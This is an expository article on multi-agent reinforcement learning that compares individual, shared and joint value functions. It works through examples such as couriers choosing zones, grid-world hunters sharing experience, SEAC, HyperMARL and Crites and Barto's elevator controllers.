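# Shared value functions for teams of learning agents

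## Individual, shared and joint value estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program receives numerical rewards after its decisions and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many methods rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several decision makers in the same environment, such as the elevators in an office building, the drivers of a taxi company or the units on one side of a computer game.

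In a team of learning agents, each agent can learn its own value function. The designers can instead train one function on all the agents' experience and let every agent use it, or train a function that predicts the result of the whole team. Researchers have worked with all three approaches since the 1990s, and more recently with teams of language models.

### Basic terms and the learning rule

The *agent* makes decisions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and a *reward* and a new state follow. Each step (state, action, reward, next state) is a *transition*, and an agent's experience is a collection of transitions. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected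 sum of rewards. The sum of rewards is the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late adds 8.1 to the return.

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q is more convenient for choosing actions, since the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the expected return from following the policy in that state.

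Nobody hands the agent these numbers. It has to estimate them, and the usual method is the temporal-difference (TD) update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is a learning rate. The bracket is the *TD error*. Suppose a courier's estimate for waiting at the station is 20. The courier delivers an order worth 4 and ends up at the harbour, where the estimate is 30. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted next value is 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, so the TD error is 31 − 20 = 11. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the station rises from 20 to 21.1. The courier can make this update before the shift ends because the estimate for the harbour stands in for the rewards still to come.

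Q-learning applies the same rule to actions, updating Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Amato (2024) notes in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning converges for one agent that sees the full state, provided the agent explores enough and the learning rate shrinks over time. This guarantee does not hold when several agents learn at the same time. When there are too many states to store the values in a table, a neural network estimates them, and training adjusts the network's parameters instead of table entries.

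### Three estimates and two questions

An *individual value* is a value function that one agent learns only from its own experience. Ten agents learn ten functions, each trained on a tenth of the data.

A *shared value function* is a function with one set of parameters, trained on the pooled transitions of all agents and used for each of them. It still takes one agent's situation as input and estimates value for that agent only. Amato calls this parameter sharing and describes it as common in cooperative problems, mostly among agents with the same actions and observations.

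A *joint value* estimates the whole team's return, given the state of the system or the actions of all agents. Its most complete form is Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which has one number for every combination of actions.

Calling a value estimate individual, shared or joint leaves much about the system unspecified. Most of that becomes clear once we know whose return the estimate predicts and where coordination happens.

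The return being predicted can be the agent's own or the team's, whether or not the agents pool their data. For example, ten drivers can pool their data to predict what one driver will earn or what the company will earn. Designers who want agents to predict the team's return often use a *team reward*, a single reward for the system's result that every agent receives in full. A team reward gives every agent the right goal, but it does not separate one agent's contribution from the others'. This is the credit assignment problem, discussed in its own section below.

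Coordination can happen in a central optimiser, which collects the agents' value estimates and assigns each agent an action. It can also be left to the agents, with each taking the action it estimates to be best. Or it can happen only in training, where the learning algorithm uses information from all the agents, which then act separately. Amato divides the field similarly, into centralised training and execution, decentralised training and execution, and centralised training for decentralised execution. The two classifications do not match exactly, since a central optimiser can use estimates that each agent learned alone.

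### Two couriers and two zones

A small example shows how much depends on the answers. Two couriers, A and B, each choose zone X, which has one order worth 10, or zone Y, which has one order worth 6. If both turn up in the same zone, a coin toss decides who takes the order. The team's earnings are then:

| | B goes to X | B goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to X | 10 | 16 |
| A goes to Y | 16 | 6 |

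Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied games in which agents with a common interest repeatedly make a single simultaneous choice. These games have no next state, so the update reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)], which keeps a running average of the rewards that followed each action.

Suppose A learns while B picks a zone at random each time. If A's reward is A's own earnings, X pays 10 when B is elsewhere and an average of 5 when B is there too, for an overall average of 7.5. Y pays 6 or 3, for an average of 4.5. If the reward is the team's earnings, X brings 16 or 10, an average of 13, and Y brings 6 or 16, an average of 11. X has the higher average under both rewards. The same calculation applies to B, so once the couriers stop experimenting and follow what they have learned, both drive to X and the team earns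 10. This is less than the average of 12 the team would earn if both couriers kept choosing at random.

Pooling the couriers' data does not change the ranking. The couriers are interchangeable, so A's and B's records have the same averages, and a single table trained on both ends up with the same 7.5 and 4.5, or the same 13 and 11. It needs about half as many rounds to reach those values, which matters when experience is scarce.

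Coordinating through a dispatcher helps even with the poor estimates. If the dispatcher uses the estimates of 7.5 and 4.5 and may send at most one courier to each order, it gets the highest estimated total by filling both orders, and the team earns 16. Earlier, the two couriers went wrong because they acted on the same ranking without regard to each other.

A table over joint actions has one entry for each cell of the payoff table, so it directly shows the best joint actions. "A to X, B to Y" and "A to Y, B to X" are both worth 16, so the table gives no reason to prefer either. If A follows one plan and B follows the other, they meet in the same zone. If each picks a plan by tossing a coin, they split up only half the time and average 12 again. Amato makes the same point about individual values. Even agents whose estimates have converged to the optimal values can fail to act optimally when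 there are several best joint policies, because each may follow its part of a different one.

Breaking a tie like this requires something from outside the table. Claus and Boutilier mention communication and imposed rules, such as giving the richer zone to the courier with the lower number. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) treats coordination as a game in which each outcome is worth the same to every player, and studies how the players can reach a convention through repeated play.

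### Why the environment keeps changing

The values 13 and 11 hold only if B goes to X half of the time. If B goes to X with probability p and the reward is shared by the team, X is worth 16 − 6p to A and Y is worth 6 + 10p, so Y is better when p is above 0.625. If A's reward is A's own earnings, the values are 10 − 5p and 3 + 3p, and Y is better only when p is above 0.875.

The ranking flips because B has learned something, even though the zones and the orders stay the same. From A's side, B is part of the environment, so the environment has changed. This is called *non-stationarity*. The single-agent learning rule assumes that an action taken in a given state has the same prospects over time, which doesn't hold when a partner is also learning. Amato writes that it is still an open question under what assumptions independent Q-learning converges in general, and what it converges to.

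A short calculation illustrates the effect of the moving target. Suppose both couriers receive the team reward, start with values of 13 for X and 11 for Y, learn at a rate of 0.1, always choose the higher value and never experiment. Each joint trip to X earns 10 and lowers the value of X. After eleven trips it is 10.94, just below the 11 for Y, so both couriers switch to Y at the same time, earn 6 and lower the value of Y to 10.5. They then return to X, and the same thing happens twice more. By then the value of Y is about 9.65, and because the value of X cannot fall below 10, the couriers stay at X for good.

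If A tries Y once while B is at X, the team earns 16. A's value for Y rises to about 10.3, above its value for X. B also receives the reward of 16, so its value for X rises to about 10.6. After this one trial, the agents go to different zones.

With a shared table the same experiment fails. Both couriers' updates change the same two entries, X ends up with the higher value for both, and they meet there again. Two agents in the same situation with the same value function rank their options identically, which is a drawback when the task requires them to act differently. In practice the drawback is often smaller. Amato points out that agents with a common network can still behave differently because they observe different things, and that designers can add the agent's number to the input. The couriers' shared function could then rank the options differently for each of them.

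In one of Claus and Boutilier's tests, two agents earned 10 if their actions matched and nothing if they did not. Under purely random exploration, both actions averaged 5, so neither looked better. When the agents gradually shifted towards the action with the higher estimate, independent learners, which track only their own actions, coordinated quickly. Over 100 trials, they settled on each of the two matching outcomes about half of the time. Agents that learned values for joint actions did only somewhat better. They had more information, but they still chose an action by averaging over what they expected their partner to do, and that average was roughly the same as the independent learners' estimate.

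Claus and Boutilier also give a convergence result for these repeated games. If the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying every action, and the share of experimental moves shrinks towards zero, then both kinds of learner almost surely end in an equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Two couriers at X are not in equilibrium, since either could raise the team's earnings from 10 to 16 by leaving. The bad outcome therefore comes from learning against a random partner and then ceasing to experiment, and separate learners who keep adapting can escape it. The escape may be slow, because each move to a better combination takes longer as exploration fades, and Claus and Boutilier question how useful the guarantee is in complicated games.

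An equilibrium can also be a poor one. Another of Claus and Boutilier's games has two best combinations worth 10 each, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty when each agent plays its part of a different best combination. If the penalty is heavy, early random play makes the actions in the best combinations look bad, and the agents settle on the safe one. Joint values do help here, because agents that have learned the value of every combination can tell that 10 is available. Claus and Boutilier used these values to steer exploration towards actions with a high best-case value, weighted by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action. With a penalty of 10, the agents reached an optimal combination every time, whereas ordinary exploration sometimes left them at 2.

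Independent learners can use some of that optimism too. Amato describes distributed Q-learning, a method by Lauer and Riedmiller in which an agent raises its estimate when a result is better than expected and ignores worse results, on the reasoning that these probably came from a partner who was experimenting. The couriers' estimates for both zones would rise to 16, the best result that ever followed from either, so the zones would tie again. To break the tie, each agent remembers the action that first produced its best value. After the first lucky split, A remembers one zone and B the other. The method can overestimate values when the environment itself is random. If zone Y gave a reward of 50 once in a hundred visits and otherwise nothing, an optimistic courier would value it at 50. A milder variant, hysteretic Q-learning, uses a high learning rate for results that are better than expected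 and a low one for results that are worse.

### How joint actions multiply

A joint table holds much more information, but its size can make it impractical to learn. With n agents and k actions each, it needs an entry for each of the kⁿ joint actions in every state. Two couriers choosing between two zones have four joint actions. Ten couriers with two zones have 1,024, and twenty couriers with ten zones have 10²⁰, more than any fleet could try even once. For the same twenty couriers, separate tables need 200 entries per state in total, and a shared table needs ten.

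*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) describes joint-action learning as intractable for problems "of even a moderate size", and lists scalability, robustness and faster convergence as possible advantages of independent learners. Some methods fall between joint-action and independent learning. Amato describes coordination graphs, which write the joint value as a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents, so that an algorithm can find the best joint action without listing every one. Other methods, covered in the section on StarCraft, split the joint value into one part per agent and combine the parts by addition or by a more flexible rule under which raising one part never lowers the total.

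### Partial views and centralised training

So far the couriers have known everything except each other's choice, but real agents usually see only part of the situation. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. The next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions, with some randomness. After each step, each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal little about the true state, and the team receives one common reward. The model also includes a discount factor or a fixed number of steps. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of actions and observations.

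Finding the best policy is far harder for a Dec-POMDP than for a single controller that sees the full state. According to Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), the computation needed in the worst case grows polynomially with the size of the problem for the single controller, but essentially doubly exponentially for the Dec-POMDP. For example, an agent with two possible observations per step has 7 possible histories over three steps, so with two actions it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Over five steps it has 31 histories and about two billion policies, and a pair of such agents has more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

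Exact solutions are infeasible for most real problems, and the most common compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Training takes place beforehand, typically in a simulator, where the algorithm can use any available information, including the true state, the observations and actions of all agents, and a joint value. After training, each agent acts on its own history and needs no messages from the others. For the couriers, the algorithm could learn the joint table, pick one of the two plans worth 16, and give A the rule "go to X" and B the rule "go to Y". A single procedure thus breaks the tie in advance. Agents that must learn while acting, with no prior training phase, cannot use this approach.

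Many of these methods use an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which is a value function used to evaluate the actor's choices during training. This evaluation often uses the TD error, with a positive error making the action more likely in future and a negative error making it less likely. Only the actor is needed when the agent acts, so the critic can use information that the agent will never have. A *central critic* receives information from all agents.

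Amato traces centralised training to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, where it was natural to work out a solution for the whole team and then give each member a part. Planning researchers adopted the idea around 2002, and reinforcement learning researchers took it from them. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term, and he reads it broadly to cover any information or coordination during learning that is not available when the agents act. By that reading, a shared value function counts as centralised training even if the agents never communicate afterwards.

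## What hunters in a grid world gain by sharing experience

The couriers' shared table reached the same values as two separate tables in about half as many rounds. Tan (1993) measured this kind of gain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by comparing simulated hunters that learned alone with hunters that shared sightings, records of past hunts or learned values. Tan also estimated how much communication each form of sharing required.

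### The hunt

Hunters and prey move around a grid, one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and the prey move at random. In the simpler tasks, a hunter catches a prey when the two are in the same cell. The capture earns a reward, every move without a capture brings a penalty, and the trial ends with the first capture. A hunter therefore collects the most reward by catching prey quickly.

Each hunter sees only a limited field around itself, and its state is the relative position of the nearest prey. If the field extends two cells in each direction, a prey in the lower left corner gives the state (−2, 2). This field has 25 positions, so with one extra state for when no prey is in sight, the hunter has at most 26 states. With four possible moves in each state, it has at most 104 Q-values to learn.

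The hunters use Q-learning and choose their moves at random, with better moves more likely. The probability of action a in state x is

p(a | x) = e^(Q(x, a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(x, b)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature T controls the randomness. With T = 1, a move worth 2 beats a single alternative worth 1 about 73% of the time, and with T = 0.5 about 88% of the time. Tan counted the steps to a capture during training under this rule, and then again in tests where the hunters always took the move with the highest value. Hunters that learned alone already needed far fewer steps than hunters that moved at random, so they served as the benchmark for cooperation.

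### Sharing sightings

Tan began with one hunter and a scout that moved at random and could not catch prey. At each step the scout reported its move and what it saw. The hunter tracked the scout's position to work out where any prey the scout saw was relative to the hunter. It used the scout's report only when it saw no prey itself. The hunter needed fewer steps to capture prey with the scout's help, and a scout with a wider field of view helped more.

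When two hunters scouted for each other, the benefit depended on how far they could see. With the widest field of view, they beat independent hunters in both training and testing. With the narrowest, sharing slowed training and made no difference in the tests. Tan attributes this to a short-sighted partner losing the prey too soon for the other hunter to learn how to catch up with it.

### Sharing tables and past hunts

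In the next experiments, two hunters pursued one prey that either could catch alone, and they did not share sightings. In one version, both used and updated the same table of Q-values, which is the simplest form of a shared value function. The table predicts one hunter's return, and each hunter uses it to choose its own actions. The table received two updates per step instead of one, and the pair learned much faster than two independent hunters.

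Tan also let the hunters keep separate tables and average them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. All three intervals sped up learning, though the best interval depended on how far the hunters could see. In another version, a hunter that caught a prey sent the whole episode to its partner, which replayed it to update its own table as if it had made the catch. This doubled the experience available to each hunter. Episodes from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey helped even more.

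The early advantage of cooperation was statistically significant, but Tan found no conclusive evidence that one form of sharing between learners was better than another. Averaging requires hunters to send whole tables, which takes a lot of communication when the tables are large or the exchanges frequent. With a shared table, each hunter sends only its current sensation, action and reward, but this method assumes that the hunters are alike. Hunters can share episodes even when their fields of view differ, as long as the receiver can interpret them.

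Independent hunters eventually performed as well as hunters that shared experience, but they took longer to reach that level. That makes sense for this task, because a hunter can discover the best move in each of its 26 states without help. A partner's data fills the hunter's table sooner, but the table still describes only the position of the nearest prey.

### When one hunter is not enough

Tan then changed the rules so that a capture required two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters learned to run straight at the nearest one. They succeeded only when they happened to choose the same prey. Their performance kept fluctuating, because a hunter that cannot see its partner cannot tell whether they are both chasing the same prey.

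Hunters that also sensed their partner's relative position learned more slowly at first than the independent hunters, but eventually caught prey in fewer steps. Adding mutual scouting slowed early learning further but also further reduced the final number of steps. The ranking was the same with a single prey, even though running straight at it might seem sufficient. Tan suspected that the hunters had learned to herd the prey, but their movements were hard to analyse.

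The slow start comes from the larger table. If a hunter describes its partner the same way it describes the prey, 26 states become 26² = 676, and a second partner would make it 17,576. Tan's plots for the joint task cover 10,000 trials, compared with 500 for the task that one hunter could do alone.

Joint capture improved because the hunters' states contained more information. Tan did not test a shared table on this task, so the experiment does not show whether sharing one would have shortened the slow start.

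Learning values centrally is a different remedy, but it was less reliable in a recent grid-world test. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and centralised Q-learning for predators and prey with limited speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even though the agents could observe the full state.

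### Pooled data with separate networks

Tan's hunters either shared a table or kept their own and exchanged information. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) develops the second approach for neural networks. In its method, SEAC, each agent has its own actor and critic but trains both on the transitions of all agents. Because the agents share data but not parameters, each critic falls between an individual value function and a shared one.

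Agent i adjusts its actor to reduce the loss

L(φᵢ) = − log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; φᵢ) δᵢ(i) − λ Σ_(k≠i) wᵢₖ log π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) δᵢ(k)

wᵢₖ = π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) / π(aₖ | oₖ; φₖ)

Here φᵢ are the parameters of agent i's actor, and π(a | o; φᵢ) is the probability that it chooses action a after observation o. The term δᵢ(k) = rₖ + γVᵢ(oₖ′) − Vᵢ(oₖ) is the TD error for agent k's transition, calculated with agent i's critic. The first part of the loss is the ordinary actor-critic loss for the agent's own action, and the sum applies the same rule to the other agents' actions. The critic's loss sums squared TD errors in the same way, with the same weights on the other agents' data.

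The weight wᵢₖ corrects for the data coming from another agent's policy. Suppose B turned left with a probability of 0.5. If A would have turned left there with a probability of 0.25, left turns are twice as common in B's data as they would be in A's, so A gives the transition a weight of 0.5. If A's probability were 0.75, the weight would be 1.5. The factor λ sets the overall influence of other agents' experience. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found that its value had little effect on the results. The method assumes that the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions and can learn something useful from one another, but their rewards may differ.

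They tested SEAC in four environments where rewards are rare:

- Three predators chase a prey that has learned to escape, and at least two must be next to it to succeed.
- Three StarCraft marines fight three others and receive a reward only at the end of the battle.
- Foragers with different skill levels collect food, some of which they can pick up only together. The score is the fraction collected.
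- Warehouse robots carry shelves to a delivery point and back. The score is the number of deliveries in 500 steps.

One comparison method trained each agent separately on its own data, and the other trained a single network for all agents. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Separate learning | One shared network | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
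| StarCraft, three marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, two agents, cooperative | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20 grid, four agents | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 11 grid, four agents | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |

SEAC had the highest average in every row of the table, but some of its leads are more convincing than others. In the smaller warehouse, its lead over separate learning is within the variation between runs. The StarCraft score near zero means the marines learned to run away rather than win. On the easiest foraging task, which is not in the table, the three methods performed about equally well.

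The gain in speed resembles Tan's. In the warehouse, SEAC's scores began to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that separate learners needed, where N is the number of agents. The computation took less than 3% longer.

Unlike Tan's hunters, SEAC's agents also ended up with better results. Christianos and colleagues suggest this is because pooling experience keeps the agents at a similar skill level. When warehouse robots learn separately, the first to become competent takes all the deliveries and leaves the others little to learn from. A marine whose partners cannot yet fight learns to avoid fighting. In Tan's simpler task, a slow learner could still catch up by itself. When an agent's opportunities to learn depend on how good the others are, faster learning can also change the team's final performance.

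The same argument does not explain why a single shared network scored lower, since that network also learns from every agent. Christianos and colleagues attribute its lower final scores to the agents' identical policies, which limit coordination. SEAC's networks start from different random parameters and can become more different during training. In one warehouse task they did so only slightly, with most weights between 0.5 and 1.5. Pooling experience brought smaller gains when the researchers applied it to a deep version of Q-learning.

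### When agents need different roles

Sharing parameters is most awkward when agents in similar situations should do different things, as the couriers should. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used two games to isolate this problem. One rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the other rewards them for choosing the same action. The agents play for ten steps and see everyone's previous actions. The researchers trained a separate policy network for each agent, a single shared network, and a shared network that also receives the agent's number as input.

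| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with agent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents, the best choice for one game is nearly useless for the other. Adding the agent's number helps when the agents should differ, but it closes only a small part of the gap and makes matching harder.

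In principle, a large enough network that takes each agent's number as input can represent a different policy for every agent, but training it is difficult. Each agent's experience pushes the shared parameters in some direction, and when two agents see the same thing but need different actions, the pushes can oppose each other. Tessera and colleagues compared these directions and found that they did conflict in the network that received both the observation and the number. When they removed the observation and left only the number, the conflict nearly disappeared and the agents did better at choosing different actions, even though they had less information.

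Most tasks require observations. HyperMARL keeps them and adds a second network, which takes the agent's identity and generates the parameters of that agent's own policy and critic. The agents still share what they learn through this second network, but the observation and the identity enter different networks. On a task in which four agents must disperse, HyperMARL matched the results of training a separate network for each agent.

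*Selective sharing* is another compromise. It divides the agents into groups, such as one for each type of robot, and gives each group its own network. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) places it on a spectrum between full sharing and separate networks.

*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) compared methods from across this spectrum. Full sharing beat separate networks in foraging and StarCraft tasks, where agents mostly do well by acting alike, but did worse in simulated robots in which different agents control different body parts. In one of these robots, the front and hind legs need to move differently, but their agents all receive the same observation, so a shared network that isn't given agent numbers cannot distinguish them.

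Selective sharing did not reliably combine the advantages of both approaches. One method that forms groups from early training data did poorly in foraging and StarCraft. On the robots, the results of grouping varied because the right number of groups differed between tasks. Kim and colleagues' own method, Prism, does not use groups. It breaks a shared network's weights into common components and lets each agent weaken or switch off some of them. Prism was competitive in both kinds of task, but Kim and colleagues had to tune the proportion of components that all agents use equally.

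An agent's type is not always a good guide to grouping either. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how differently agents affect and respond to their environment during training. In easier StarCraft battles, the measured differences often did not match the unit types, and in one battle different units even moved towards the same policy. In harder battles, the differences matched the types closely. Teams of identical units also developed a division of labour. Hu and colleagues therefore regroup the agents periodically during training. Their method matched or beat the alternatives they tested, but it trained at about 71% of the speed of full sharing, compared with 95% for separate networks.

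## Four elevators that minimise one waiting time

Tan's hunters each learned from their own rewards. In *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Crites and Barto (1998) instead gave every agent in a team the same penalty. Each of the four agents controlled one elevator car in a simulated ten-storey building and learned to reduce the waiting times of all passengers, including those another car would pick up. They trained the team both with one network shared by all four cars and with a separate network for each car.

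### The building and its traffic

The simulation covers an afternoon rush hour, when most people are leaving. On average, 84 people arrive at each of the nine upper floors during the hour and head for the lobby, 756 in all. A car holds 20 passengers and passes a floor in 1.45 seconds at full speed. Each stop adds 7.19 seconds for the car to slow down, open and close its doors, and speed up again.

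Keeping the cars apart is much of the difficulty. The oldest automatic controllers stopped each car at the nearest call in its direction of travel, and could not prevent several cars from reaching a floor at about the same time, which elevator engineers call *bunching*. Suppose a round trip takes two minutes. If four cars are evenly spaced, one comes by every 30 seconds, and a passenger who arrives at a random moment waits 15 seconds on average. If the four cars travel together, the average wait is a minute. Zoning, which gives each car its own part of the building, keeps the cars apart but makes them less flexible.

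The state includes the 18 call buttons on the landings, the 40 buttons inside the cars, and the position and direction of each car. These alone have more than 10²² combinations. The state also includes the time since each call was made, which is continuous. The number of people waiting at each lit button and their destinations are part of the state too, but the controller cannot observe them.

A table of that size is impractical, so Crites and Barto used small neural networks with 47 inputs and 20 hidden units. The inputs describe the calls from people going down, the position and direction of the car that has to decide, and the approximate positions of the other cars, without identifying which car is at which position.

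### What a car can decide

A stopped car can move up or down, and a moving car can stop at the next floor or continue past it. Passengers' expectations rule out some of these actions. A car must stop where a passenger wants to get off, and it cannot turn around until it has served all the buttons pressed inside it for its current direction. Crites and Barto added three rules of their own:

- A car stops only where someone wants to get on or off.
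- A car does not stop to pick up passengers where another car has already stopped.
- A car that could go either way goes up, because the traffic tends to push cars towards the bottom of the building.

The only choice left to learn is whether to stop or continue. The rule against stopping beside another car also prevents the simplest form of bunching before the agents learn anything.

### One cost for every car

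At any moment, the cost rate is the sum of the squared times that waiting passengers have waited so far. Squaring favours even service. Waits of 2 and 8 seconds have the same average as waits of 4 and 6 seconds, but a mean square of 34 instead of 26.

Because this penalty builds up throughout the wait, a passenger who waits w seconds adds w³/3 before discounting, so doubling a wait multiplies its penalty by eight. Wan, Lee and Shin (2024) tested such a penalty in a simulated 20-storey building in *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*. When they changed the penalty rate from a constant per waiting passenger to the square of the wait, the average wait rose only from 22.0 to 22.3 seconds. The longest wait fell from about 248 to 203 seconds, although it varied considerably between tests.

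The cars make decisions at irregular intervals, so a fixed discount per step is a poor fit. Crites and Barto discount by elapsed time instead. A cost that arises τ seconds from now is multiplied by e^(−βτ), with β = 0.01, so a cost one minute away counts for about 55% of its full amount. If a car takes action a in state x at time t₁ and makes its next decision in state y at time t₂, the update is

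Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [C + e^(−β(t₂ − t₁)) min_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)]

C is the discounted cost that accumulates between the two decisions. It is the integral of e^(−β(τ − t₁)) c(τ) from t₁ to t₂, where c(τ) is the cost rate. This is ordinary Q-learning with a minimum instead of a maximum, because lower costs are better.

A fixed discount per decision can work better in practice than discounting by time. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) found this in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, where they simulated six elevators at a university in Amsterdam. Their simulation included nights, when hours could pass between calls, and discounting by time then shrank the value of the next state to almost nothing. Crites and Barto simulated a rush hour, which had no such gaps.

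### Why the cost looks noisy to one car

Suppose car A continues past the sixth floor and makes its next decision five seconds later. A passenger on the ninth floor had already waited 10 seconds when A chose to continue, and is still waiting at the next decision. This adds about 770 to A's cost. If car B had collected the passenger straight away, A's cost for the same choice would have been about 770 lower.

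Random arrivals, the hidden parts of the state and the other cars' learning add to the noise. Crites and Barto did not correct for any of this. Their method relies on many similar decisions, over which good and bad luck fall about equally on "stop" and "continue", so the average effect of A's own choice becomes visible. The next section describes rewards designed to remove such noise.

Learning this way takes a lot of experience. Each system trained for 60,000 simulated hours, which took four days on a workstation of the time. A building with one such rush hour a day would need 164 years to collect as much experience.

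The cars chose their actions with a temperature rule like the one Tan's hunters used. Crites and Barto found that lowering the temperature slowly was crucial, because all the agents are incompetent at first and a gradual reduction in random choices lets them improve together. In single training runs with the temperature lowered at different speeds, the average squared wait was 581 after 950 hours, 376 after 3,750 hours and 313 after 60,000 hours. Most of the improvement therefore took only a small fraction of the longest training time.

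The simulator records when every passenger arrives, but a real elevator system detects only when someone presses the button. Crites and Barto therefore also trained a version that estimated later arrivals from recent traffic at each floor. Its average wait was 15.3 seconds, compared with 15.2 for the version trained on exact times. The version trained on exact times could also be used in practice, because it needs those times only to calculate the penalty used in training.

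### One network or four

In RLp ("parallel"), all four cars train and use a single network, which is their shared value function. In RLd ("decentralised"), each car trains its own network as an individual value function. Both designs predict the waiting-time penalty for the whole building, but each prediction is based on one car's observations and action, without the other cars' choices as input.

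*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996) reported the following averages over 30 simulated hours. System time is the wait plus the ride.

| Controller | Wait (seconds) | Squared wait | System time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | 21.4 | 674 | 47.7 |
| ESA, the best heuristic | 15.1 | 338 | 47.1 |
| RLd, four networks | 14.9 | 326 | 41.8 |
| RLp, one network | 14.4 | 296 | 42.1 |

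After every event, the Empty the System Algorithm (ESA) searches for the fastest way to serve everyone, assuming nobody else will arrive. It uses the true queue lengths, which a real system cannot observe. A version that estimates them had an average wait of 15.8 seconds.

The learned controllers beat ESA most clearly on system time, which is about five seconds shorter. Most of that reduction comes from shorter rides, although training penalised only waiting time.

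The controllers also coped with passengers travelling up from the lobby, who were not included in training. With four such passengers a minute, the average wait was 18.7 seconds for RLp and 20.1 for ESA. But with two a minute, 1.2% of RLp's passengers waited longer than a minute, compared with 0.5% under FIM, another search-based controller.

The gap between RLp and RLd is much less secure. RLp's squared wait is 30 points lower in the table, but RLd has a slightly shorter system time. RLd did marginally better in Crites and Barto's earlier paper, *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, and in the 1998 article, with a squared wait of 313 against 320 for RLp. The networks differed slightly, since Barto's table comes from designs with a separate network for each action, while the 320 comes from a single network with two outputs. If such a detail can reverse the ranking,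 the ranking is weak evidence about the value of sharing.

The margins of error do not settle the matter either. For the 1998 results, Crites and Barto give a 95% margin of about 5 points on the squared wait, which covers the random traffic in the 30 test hours but not the variation between training runs. That variation can be substantial. In the runs at different speeds, one with 15,000 hours of training ended with a squared wait of 361, worse than the 353 of a run half as long. RLp also led in Barto's tests with upward traffic, but those tests reused networks trained on downward traffic, so a lucky training run would have helped in all of them.

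A better explanation for the similar scores is that the two designs learned nearly the same behaviour. Crites and Barto tested all the networks on 573 decisions from one simulated hour. RLd's four networks all made the same choice in 505 of them, and RLp's network matched that choice in 493 of those 505. One car's experience was evidently enough to train a good controller for the whole building, since the squared wait was between 315 and 333 when a single RLd network controlled all four cars, close to the 313 of the four networks together.

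That limits what the comparison can show about pooling. RLp's network learned from the decisions of all four cars and each RLd network from the decisions of only one, but after 60,000 hours even a quarter of the data was plenty. Any advantage from pooling would be easier to see early in training, as it was with Tan's hunters.

### How identical networks produce different actions

The two couriers with a shared table went to the same zone because they chose at the same moment and had the same information. Elevator cars usually have different information, because each car's inputs describe the building from its own position. A car at the eighth floor and a car at the third therefore get different estimates from the same network. The cars also usually make their decisions at different times. If one car stops for a call, the situation has changed when the next car approaches that floor, and the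 rule against stopping beside another car may prevent it from stopping there.

Crites and Barto also measured how much information the cars needed. They trained separate networks for 12,000 hours with different descriptions of the calls and of the other cars. Each result is the average squared wait from a single training run.

| Information about calls | Approximate positions of other cars | Counts of other cars above and below | Nothing about other cars |
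|---|---|---|---|
| Which floors, and for how long | 370 | 428 | 474 |
| Which floors only | 471 | 409 | 553 |
| Number of calls above and below | 449 | 390 | 530 |
| None | 1161 | 778 | 827 |

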